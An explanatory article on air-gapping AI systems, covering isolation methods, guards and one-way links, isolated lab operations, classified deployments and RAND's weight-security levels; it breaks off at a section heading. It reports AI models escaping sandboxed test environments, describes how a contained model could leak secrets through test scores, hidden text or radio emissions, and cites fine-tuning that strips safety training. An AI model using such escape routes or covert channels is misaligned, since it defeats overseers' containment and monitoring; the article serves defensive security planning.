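# Air-gapping key AI systems as a security measure and a policy proposal

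## What an air gap is and what it would protect in AI

An air gap is the separation of a computer or network from every outside network. No cable or radio link connects them, so data moves in or out only when a person carries it, usually on a disk or memory stick. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and industrial plants have relied on air gaps for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), people have proposed air gaps to stop thieves from copying the most capable models, to stop models that can hack from reaching outside computers, and to shield critical infrastructure such as power and water from attack. Each use isolates something different and guards against a different opponent.

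### The air gap and its near relatives

The usual definition of an air gap comes from Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work for people who write internet standards. The systems have no physical connection, and any logical connection between them is not automated, so data moves only by hand and under human control. Shirey's example is a room with computer A on one side, computer B on the other, and a person who carries a disk across. CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives nearly the same definition in its glossary and credits it to a 2015 instruction on national security systems.

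Defining an air gap as "no physical connection" leaves it unclear whether Wi-Fi is allowed. In 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of website certificates agree on common rules, discussed adding the words "or wirelessly" (quoted in a reply by Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*). An air gap in the full sense excludes both physical and wireless connections.

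The human part of the definition matters as much as the physical separation. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a system's *logical perimeter* includes everyone who receives its output without a reliable human review, and the place where that review happens is commonly called the air gap. On this reading, the person with the disk reviews the files as well as carrying them. If she copies them across without looking at them, the outside machine effectively becomes part of the system.

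An example helps distinguish an air gap from measures that people often mistake for it. At a hypothetical company, staff work on laptops connected to an office network, and a router connects that network to the internet. A server in a back room holds an AI model, and one cable connects it to the office network.

The server is currently *on-premises*, meaning the company keeps it in its own building instead of renting one in a cloud provider's data centre. The company therefore controls the hardware, but an intruder who gets into a laptop through an infected email can still reach the server over the network cable.

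Suppose the company now puts a *firewall* on the cable, a device or program that checks traffic against a set of rules and passes only what they allow. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes firewalls as very flexible and as typically the main protection for industrial equipment. But traffic can still pass through the cable, so security depends on the rules being correct and the firewall having no exploitable flaws. NIST also observes that organisations vary considerably in how they handle outbound traffic, and advises them to consider making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. It is fairly common for a server to block connections from outsiders but be free to connect to any outside machine, which is a poor arrangement for a model that might misbehave.

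A *sandbox* is a restricted environment inside the server, enforced mostly by software, in which a program can use only certain files and functions. The server's network cable may stay plugged in, and the sandbox may deliberately leave a route to the internet open, for instance so that the program can fetch software it needs. A program that exploits a flaw in the sandbox can reach whatever the server can reach.

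The company could also replace the cable with a *one-way link*, or data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A link pointing towards the server delivers data and updates but carries nothing back. A link pointing away from the server delivers results to the office but doesn't let anyone there send commands. A one-way link is much harder to breach than a firewall, but it isn't strictly an air gap, because data still crosses without a person handling it.

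To create a true air gap, the company unplugs the server's network cable, removes its wireless card and has an employee carry data on disks. An air gap can also surround several machines. For example, ten servers wired only to each other form an air-gapped network.

### Two older traditions

The practice comes from both classified work and industry, which had opposite concerns. Intelligence agencies kept top-secret files on separate machines from merely sensitive ones, so a single desk might hold as many as six computers. The usual rules let data move from a less secret network to a more secret one with few checks, but require strict checks in the other direction because a mistake there would reveal a secret.

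In industry, the aim was to protect the industrial process itself. According to NIST, engineers designed traditional control systems to run safely and reliably without outside connections. Where plants keep their control networks separate, readings can often leave with light checks, but operators scrutinise what comes in because a false command can wreck a machine or hurt someone. Much of that isolation has since disappeared, as companies connected their plants to business networks and cloud services to save money and react faster. Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity* says the old self-contained networks are no longer realistic.

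Both traditions have come into the debate on AI, and it helps to know which one a given proposal draws on.

### What there is to isolate in an AI system

A modern AI model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. RAND, an American research organisation, described them in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of data, measure how far its output is from what was wanted, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer saves the weights as files. By then the developer has paid for the chips, electricity and researchers' work needed to produce them. Anyone with a copy of the files can run the model without the developer and remove the developer's restrictions.

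*Serving* a model means loading the weights onto chips and answering requests. A user's question travels over the internet to a data centre, the model computes a reply, and the reply travels back. The weights stay in the data centre, but the machine that holds them is now indirectly connected to the public. Many organisations only use models that others run, so they have no weights to air-gap. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) published guidance on secure deployment that applies only to organisations running AI systems themselves.

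A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is a model placed inside a program that acts on what the model writes. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the result to the model as text, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. The commands can open web pages, run code or log in to other computers, so an agent can reach whatever the machine executing its commands can reach. That machine may not be the one that holds the model's weights. The weights may be in a guarded data centre while the commands run on a customer's laptop, in which case isolating one machine does not isolate the other.

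### Three purposes, three opponents

An air gap meant to prevent theft isolates the weights and every machine that loads them. The potential thieves are criminals, rival companies or foreign intelligence services, perhaps with an employee's help. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for the strongest of these attackers. SL5 is the highest level on a five-level scale, devised at RAND, that grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand. In the standard's overview, they assume state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. The standard's physical requirements draw on the US rules for rooms that hold classified information.

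The main concern here is outgoing traffic, particularly its volume. A model with 175 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 350 gigabytes, whereas an answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. In *Security Architecture*, a part of the standard, Thiergart and colleagues therefore add a physical limit on bandwidth at the boundary of the enclosure that holds the weights, so that the files cannot leave even if other defences fail. Although a model's outputs are small, the part called *Threat Model* includes them among the assets to protect, because a rival could use enough of them to train an imitation.

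The second purpose is containment, which means keeping a running model from acting outside its assigned environment. The model's tools and the machine that executes its commands are behind the gap, and the opponent, the model itself, is there from the start. Outgoing traffic again matters most, but limiting its volume gives hardly any protection. A stolen password or a command that exploits a software flaw may fit into a few hundred bytes, so a link far too slow for stealing 350 gigabytes would still carry an attack.

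James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed an early design for this purpose, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) presented in April 2025. They treat advanced AI as a potentially rogue actor. Their design, Guillotine, is a hypervisor (the layer of software that runs virtual computers and keeps them apart) with an air gap, limits enforced in hardware, and fail-safes comparable to those of a nuclear power plant.

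Theft and containment overlap when a model tries to copy its own weights to an outside machine. *Threat Model*, by Thiergart and colleagues, classes a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intend, as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of the danger, but the 2026 revision contains no measures specific to misaligned models. However, in Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile of the standard's lead author, her task force says it wants both to keep unsafe models from spreading to malicious actors and to contain the risk of losing control of them.

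The third purpose of an air gap is to protect operational technology (OT), and there need not be any AI behind the gap. NIST defines OT as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment, from industrial controllers to transport systems. The attacker could be anyone outside the gap, whether a person using an AI model to find a way in or an AI agent that nobody is directing. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reported that more than 100 companies signed an open letter on this danger in August 2026. The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk.

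For infrastructure, the main danger is incoming traffic. NIST gives the example of a power plant that controls the electricity supply to a large military installation. The plant's managers judge that disclosing its live sensor readings would do no harm, but that corrupting or losing them could do a great deal. (They rate confidentiality somewhat higher for the system as a whole, because details of how it works would be useful to an attacker.) A one-way link out of such a plant lets engineers elsewhere watch the readings but blocks any command sent over that link. To protect an AI model's weights, the link has to point inwards, so that data can enter but the weights can't leave through it.

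### One phrase, several policies

Proposals to isolate AI were in print before 2026. They became a public issue that summer, after two OpenAI models broke out of a sandboxed test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026), and after Anthropic found that its models had escaped what the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* calls "supposedly sealed-off environments". In October, more than 400 scientists asked developers to air-gap cyber-capable models (those that can find and exploit software flaws) by default until there are safer ways to connect them.

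That request can be read in different ways. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren't made, scientists warn* quotes the scientists describing airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet". NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* explains it as a physical cut, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* as physical or "logical" isolation, meaning separation by software settings. In the example company, a setting that blocks the server's internet access would satisfy the loosest of these definitions, but the cable to the office would still be in place, so an agent on the server could reach the internet through a laptop.

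Even with the strict definition, "air-gap AI" does not specify who must do what. A rule to prevent theft would apply to the few developers whose weights spies would want to steal, and it would conflict with their business because paying customers need access to the model. A rule covering only the testing of cyber-capable models would apply to laboratories and government testers for some weeks and end on release, after which the same weights might run on internet-connected machines. A rule about infrastructure would apply to electricity and water companies, some of which may not use AI.

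Software vendors use "air gap" in yet another sense. VIDIZMO offers an "air-gapped deployment model" in which the AI runs inside a customer's own isolated network, mainly for defence and intelligence. This protects the customer's documents but slightly raises the risk that someone steals the model's weights, because it puts another copy of them in another building.

The differences are clearest for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, so a laboratory that air-gaps its own copy prevents no theft and contains only that copy. An air gap around a waterworks, however, offers the same protection whether the attacker's model is public, stolen or rented.

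## How an isolated AI facility is built and run

A data center with no outside network connection still has to bring in chips, software, data and staff, and nobody would pay for it if the results couldn't leave. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide to moving data between networks of different sensitivity, warns that anyone who passes a memory stick between two systems has "effectively removed or bridged the air gap". Most of the work of running an isolated facility therefore goes into managing what enters and leaves.

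If a laboratory wants to train and test a language model in a closed building, its engineers have to decide how closed the building will be before they buy anything.

### Degrees of isolation

The strictest choice is to have no link at all, with staff carrying everything in and out by hand. A remote intruder then can't send commands and see the results, and malware that arrives on a disk has to work without further instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate considers manual transfer advantageous because the connection is only temporary and gives attackers less to attack. But careless manual transfer can be less secure than a carefully inspected link. The Directorate points out that manual transfers often lack the content checks and detailed records of a well-built automated system, which can let an attacker gain a foothold.

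A one-way link is the next degree. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The hardware can't send light back, so data can flow only one way even if an attacker controls all the software on both sides. Ordinary network traffic can't cross such a link, because computers normally acknowledge what they receive and ask again for what got lost. A server on the sending side therefore ends the normal connection and forwards the data in a form that needs no reply, and a server on the far side reassembles it. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so operators often send it more than once. The US Naval Research Laboratory built a device, the Network Pump, that allows more kinds of traffic by letting short acknowledgements return. But someone who controlled both sides could pass a message out by varying the delay before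 each acknowledgement.

A one-way link that carries data into the facility can carry malware in just as easily. If the laboratory needs traffic both ways, it can install two one-way links, a design the Australian Signals Directorate describes as common. Together they form a two-way connection, so malware could arrive over one link, collect data inside and send it out over the other. Security then depends on what inspects the data at each link.

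A *guard* does that inspection. A basic firewall filters traffic mainly by source and type, whereas a guard examines the content. It blocks everything by default and passes only data that fit a description written in advance. If the laboratory sends out messages with a fixed format, such as a test's name, a date and a score, the guard can check every field. A word-processor document is much harder to check because its format has many places to hide data. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the ways of hiding data inside valid data as effectively unlimited, and concludes that a system handling complex files can reduce leaks through hidden channels but not eliminate them.

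Suppose a guard releases one whole number between 0 and 100 each day, always at the same time. Each number carries just under seven bits, so a model that controlled its own test score could signal about 300 bytes in a year. At that rate, the 350 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take more than a billion years to leave. But 300 bytes is enough for a password, and an accomplice who knew the code could read it from the scores. If the laboratory instead released a long written report every day, the model could send far more, and the limit would give little protection.

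Many researchers would rather work from their own desks, with the isolated machine's screen displayed on an ordinary laptop. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this "browse-up" and says nobody should ever use it to reach classified systems from an untrusted device, because an intruder on the laptop could copy the screen's contents and enter commands. It is safer to do the reverse and display an outside computer's screen on a trusted workstation inside the building.

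The agency uses the term "air-gapped" more loosely than the strict definition allows. It calls a network air-gapped even if data can cross through a permanent channel, provided the channel has strong enough inspection. A government network that officials describe as air-gapped may therefore be connected to the outside by a cable with a guard that inspects the data.

The US government regulates these channels, and an office of its National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standards. According to the NSA's page on the office, *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, a programme called Raise the Bar applies to every such system that protects classified US government information, and to those for export. CSIAC (2024), a US defence information centre, lists design requirements from July 2022 and notes that the office also runs the government's security testing. According to Owl Cyber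 Defense's *Cross Domain Solution FAQ*, data moving to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must pass over a one-way link enforced in hardware. Owl sells such hardware, so its account of the rule calls for some caution. As a basic first step in enforcement, a US memo requires defence and intelligence agencies to inventory the systems they use to move data between classified and unclassified networks, according to Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity*.

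Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says no single device at the boundary can eliminate the risk. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is for organisations that expect targeted attacks by people who can find or obtain ways to exploit software flaws unknown to those who could fix them (zero-days), and can combine several of them. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the recommended design as a pipeline whose steps build confidence in data as it moves between zones. According to the article, the NCSC is retiring its older designs for import and export, and links the revision to changes in the threat, including the use of AI to find software weaknesses.

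### Installing the machines

The hypothetical laboratory now buys its servers. An attacker who can't reach the building later may try to tamper with a part before delivery, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists interference during design, manufacture and delivery as a threat to plan for. The usual defences are to buy from vetted suppliers, track each shipment, check each delivery against the order, and reinstall the firmware (the software built into a device) from a trusted copy.

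Engineers then remove what the facility doesn't need, such as wireless cards and spare ports. They can easily overlook the management controller, a small second computer in most servers that lets technicians restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. The controller often has its own network socket. If an installer connects that socket to the building's ordinary maintenance network, the server has an outside link even though its main network cable is missing.

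Inspection can't rule out tampering, because an advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and no customer can confirm that all of them do only what they should. Isolation reduces the danger by blocking any internet signal meant to activate a tampered chip, but the chip could still corrupt the work or weaken the encryption inside the building.

Hardware also leaves the facility. Disks fail regularly in a large cluster, and the manufacturer may want them back under warranty. A failed disk can still hold part of the weights, so the laboratory has to destroy it on site or wipe it and verify the result. The Australian Signals Directorate lists secure transport and disposal among the costs that organisations often overlook.

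### Bringing in software and data

An engineer on a connected machine can type one command to download a program and the dozens of others it depends on. That command fails inside the laboratory, so someone outside has to assemble the complete set, check it and send it in. Nick Bachicha, who leads work on such transfers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, says the methods include one-way links and "sneakernet", which means carrying media by hand. Logiq, a company that sells transfer systems, says a small site may manage with strictly controlled removable media and a scanning station, while a larger programme may automate the transfer.

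Removable media are the best-known weakness of air gaps. Malware on an outside computer copies itself to a memory stick, and someone unknowingly carries it across. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the most famous malware to have crossed an air gap. A laboratory can reduce the risk by issuing its own numbered media, disabling all other ports, scanning each item on a separate machine and never reusing media inside the facility once they have been outside. These precautions usually fail because people bypass them for convenience, as when a researcher who needs a file before a deadline uses a private memory stick to avoid the queue at the scanning station.

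A digital signature lets the laboratory check that nobody has changed incoming software since the supplier signed it. The supplier calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the laboratory verifies the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the software came from the supplier, but not that it is safe. Attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code into its 2020 updates before the company signed them, so customers who verified the signatures found nothing wrong.

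The Australian Signals Directorate prefers rebuilding documents and images to searching them for known malware. Software takes the file apart, discards whatever doesn't belong to the format, and produces a new version with the same useful content. A rebuilt photograph looks nearly the same, but its underlying bytes change, so a program hidden among them no longer works.

AI creates two problems for this method. First, rebuilding a program could break it, so large packages go through with weaker checks. OPSWAT, another vendor, says that disk images, installation packages and firmware are difficult or impossible for traditional tools to inspect. Some sites open them first in a separate quarantine area to keep any damage away from the main system. Second, model weights are at least as hard to inspect. If the laboratory imports a model trained elsewhere, a guard can confirm that the file is a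 well-formed table of numbers with a valid signature, but it can't determine from the numbers how the model will behave.

The other problem is text planted in the training data to teach a model bad behaviour. Such text works through its meaning, which rebuilding is designed to preserve, so it would come through intact. The laboratory needs its own checks on where the data came from and what they contain, ideally before the transfer, since staff inside can't search the web for a passage's origin.

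### Staff and the running model

Staff leave phones, watches and other devices outside and pass through a controlled entrance. For the most dangerous actions, such as copying weights or changing a guard's settings, the laboratory can apply a *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to act together. The rule makes theft harder for a single employee and catches some mistakes. It does little if the two people collude, or if the second has approved so many requests that she no longer reads them.

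Insiders matter more in an isolated facility because they already have the access that outside attackers lack. The Australian Signals Directorate's category of insiders includes spies, but also authorised users who accidentally cause a leak, administrators who misconfigure a system or fail to update it, and employees who have been deceived. An outsider with no network connection to the facility might telephone a technician at home and persuade them that an urgent repair requires a particular file.

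The laboratory has to keep logs while the model trains or runs. Companies often send logs to a security team elsewhere or to a cloud monitoring service. An isolated facility has to keep its analysts inside or create an outgoing channel for the logs. Because an AI system's logs contain text that the model may have written, such a channel would carry the model's output out of the building in a stream that few people read closely. It is safer to put the log server deeper inside the facility and feed it over a one-way link. The machines running the model can then add entries, but nothing on them can delete entries already sent.

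Electronic equipment also leaks information without a network connection. Processors and cables give off radio waves, and power use, fan speed and indicator lights vary with the workload. Someone nearby with a receiver may be able to work out some of what a machine is doing. Malware already inside can vary these effects on purpose to send a signal. Governments have protected classified equipment against such emissions for decades, in the United States under the name TEMPEST. The defences are metal shielding around the room, filters on power lines, and enough distance between the equipment and anywhere a stranger could reach. They can be weakened when, for example, a contractor drills a hole for a pipe or staff prop open a shielded door.

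The risk from emissions depends on what the air gap is meant to prevent. A hidden radio signal carrying 1,000 bits a second to a receiver in the car park would need almost 90 years to transmit 350 gigabytes, but less than three seconds to transmit a 300-byte message. Shielding is therefore a secondary defence against the theft of a complete set of weights. It matters more for protecting short secrets, such as encryption keys, and for stopping a model from communicating with someone outside.

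### Getting results out and updates in

The laboratory's results are the hardest traffic to judge, because the laboratory exists to produce them. A guard can automatically pass a numerical score in a fixed format, but a person who understands the subject usually has to decide whether written answers, program code and research reports can leave.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. Language models produce long texts quickly, so reviewers of their output face both problems. A reviewer who reads 50 pages of code may understand what the program does and still miss a message encoded in the order of its functions or the spacing of its lines. The laboratory can use software to rewrite the layout, which destroys some of these channels, but a message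 can still be hidden in the choice of words.

The reviewer also has to judge the output itself, regardless of how sensitive the input documents are. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical military AI system that has maintenance schedules, supply information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will have difficulties in the next 60 days, and the answer is an assessment of military weaknesses that no single document contained. A guard that checks for classification labels or forbidden words could let that answer through.

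The Australian Signals Directorate singles out routine maintenance and patching as times when someone may compromise an isolated network. Every update brings in new code, but without updates old flaws stay open. Many operators delay updates by weeks or months because they reason that outsiders can't reach the flaws. That reasoning is weaker if the system contains a model that can find and exploit flaws itself, because the model is already inside the isolated network.

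Configuration errors tend to build up over years of such changes. An engineer opens a port for a repair and forgets to close it, or another department connects its network to one that already has a link into the laboratory. The Australian Signals Directorate calls the latter a cascaded connection, and a leak can travel through it to a place the original designers never considered. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *Rule 9* treats it as essential that new connections between secure networks don't undermine existing ones. Technical design can also limit the damage. A guard should fail closed, so that a crash or power cut blocks traffic instead of letting it through uninspected.

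### Language models on classified networks

Governments already run commercial language models on isolated networks. One of the better documented cases is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Venado opened in April 2024 and did about a year of other scientific work before moving to a classified network, as planned from the start (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, 2025). In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model for researchers at the country's nuclear security laboratories. OpenAI had released o3 four months earlier, so a classified machine can have a fairly recent model if the developer cooperates.

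The US military has gone further. The War Department (also known as the Department of Defense) announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks at what it calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles secret data and Level 7 is a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which reported in May that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details. The announcement doesn't describe how the department separates these networks from the outside or who inspects what passes in and out, so it is evidence that isolated deployment is happening on a large scale, but not that the isolation works.

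These deployments have a different purpose from the hypothetical laboratory. A classified network is cut off from the public internet to keep secrets in and foreign intelligence services out, but it may connect many offices and bases. An agent with broad permissions could reach other machines on the network, some of which matter far more than an ordinary website. To contain a model that misbehaved, the department would need a second boundary around it inside the network.

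Isolation also changes who controls a model. A developer that serves its model from its own data centre can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once a copy runs on a network the developer can't see, enforcing its rules depends largely on the contract and the customer. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters, reported that in February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only model from a leading AI company on the US military's classified networks, where it was available through other suppliers. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused them and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

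Replacing Claude took months. In September, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, partly because the leading model changes so often. It is unclear how much of the delay came from isolation, since new contracts and new software take time on any network. But an isolated customer has to bring each replacement in through the controlled route and test it inside, because it can't send its requests to a competitor's data centre.

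So far, these models have processed classified material but have not been trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review, the department has discussed training military versions on such material. A copy of the model would go into an accredited data centre, where company employees would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The department planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. A model trained on classified data may reproduce parts of it, so the model's weights would also have to stay inside the isolated facility. Improvements made outside could still be brought in, but the military version could not be sent back to the developer for repair.

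## Protecting model weights from theft

Stealing a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Because the developer can't recall a stolen copy, the defences have to prevent even a single theft for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, which is much of the model's total cost. RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). To run a stolen model, the thief needs computers and the model's architecture, which describes how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thinks a thief might infer it from the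 stolen files.

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some add filters that check questions and answers. The filters are separate programs, so someone who runs a stolen model leaves them out. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several experiments that tested this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals.

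Meta released Llama 2's weights publicly, but a thief who stole another model's weights would have the same kind of files. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer safeguards may be harder to remove. Still, in August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections without stealing its weights, by using the retraining service that its developer offered to customers. A developer can monitor or shut down such a service, but it has no control over a stolen copy.

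### How weights could be stolen

For its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its researchers compiled 38 ways of attacking a developer to get at the weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. They sorted the attacks into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code, usually by exploiting software flaws
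- taking over existing passwords and accounts
- breaking the access-control system itself, for example through a flaw in its encryption
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a forgotten copy on a less secure machine
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model from its answers
- unusual routes to data, including wiretaps, stray electronic signals and ways into air-gapped networks
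- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in
- tampering with suppliers' equipment, software or services
- recruiting people through bribes or extortion, or getting an agent hired

An air gap removes the remote connection that most attacks on software and passwords need. It doesn't stop a bribed employee or an armed break-in, and a tampered component may already be inside the system when it is disconnected. RAND warns that extra spending on defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for a weakness against another. Some attack tools are also cheap. One USB cable on sale for $180 could give an attacker full remote control of the device it was plugged into.

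The experts then helped RAND score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker against an average technology company with ordinary security. Eight attacks scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups, but higher for states. A company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered those eight.

### The five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels corresponds to one class of attacker and includes everything required at the levels below it. The table lists some of the measures.

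| Level | Strongest attacker the system can probably withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs, multifactor login, encryption where practicable |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers and never on staff computers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, software interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
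| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

RAND defines its highest level, SL5, more cautiously than the others, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the relevant operations.

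At SL5, a developer keeps all its weights, except copies in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. Its transfer rules should prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so an engineer may not plug in an outside device even to fix a critical fault.

The exception for production matters because most developers earn money by serving models over the internet. RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It recommended developing special hardware modelled on hardware security modules, which store encryption keys and use them without releasing them. The AI equivalent would produce a model's answers without releasing its weights.

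RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security community. It suggested that the necessary measures might take significant time, for example five years. RAND thought a developer who prioritised simpler steps could, within about a year, reduce the number of copies of the weights and of people with access to them, start a programme against insider threats, and hire outside experts to test its systems by attacking them.

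The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The most controversial measures, including many that isolation requires, were the ones that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. SL5 is therefore a considered judgement about what might work, and no developer had built such a system to test.

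### A draft standard, and voluntary promises

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has since called for a national effort to reach the highest level, Security Level 5 or SL5 (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI company managers, data centre operators and chip suppliers among its participants. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to.

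In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a preliminary draft of the task force's standard, version 0.1. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The design has an air-gapped network where researchers work and AI models run experiments. Inside that network are isolated "weight enclaves", which contain every machine with direct access to the protected weights, whether for training the model, running it or studying its internals.

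An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. When a model inside an enclave designs a research experiment, the text of the experiment crosses into the outer area, where a restricted machine runs it. The model can therefore do research quickly without unreviewed code running next to its weights.

Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and any data too large for the physical bandwidth limit at its boundary has to leave on encrypted disks. This could rule out training one model across several distant data centres, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that sites might exchange their results on disks once a day.

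The outer network may connect several sites, including offices in other cities, over encrypted links. It still counts as air-gapped, but its cables run through territory that the developer doesn't control. The draft requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It leaves open whether even this would withstand an attack by a state, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

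The air-gapped network is intended mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If they are right, isolation would cost far less revenue than it would today. But the network is for development, training and internal use, so a company that also sold access to the model would have another copy on machines connected to customers. It would still face the problem that RAND could not solve in 2024.

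Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, although the acknowledgements state that contributing doesn't imply endorsement. Developers' own promises are less strict. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025. Their security commitments vary, and most such efforts remain voluntary.

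Developers' security pledges can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The measures would make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. The assessors gave the developer's framework zero for measurable security thresholds. Secure buildings and chips also take years to obtain, so a developer that waits for evidence of danger before it starts would have a dangerous model long before it had SL5 protection.

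### How long a theft takes

A thief working over a network has to move a very large file. The minimum time is the size of the file divided by the outgoing bandwidth, the amount of data that can leave per second:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a link that carries 1 gigabit (one billion bits) a second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The table shows the same calculation for slower links, and for a thief who first compresses the file to a sixteenth of its size.

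| Outgoing bandwidth available to the thief | Full size (2 terabytes) | After sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 1 kilobit a second | 507 years | 32 years |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that the thief can use the whole link without interruption, which is unlikely on a monitored network.

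A longer theft gives the defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of detecting the theft on any given day, and that detection stops it. The chance that the thief finishes is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of days, which is about 16 per cent over 185 days and about 89 per cent over 12 days. Compressing the weights greatly reduces the number of days, though it doesn't make the thief any harder to spot on a particular day.

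### How far weights can be compressed

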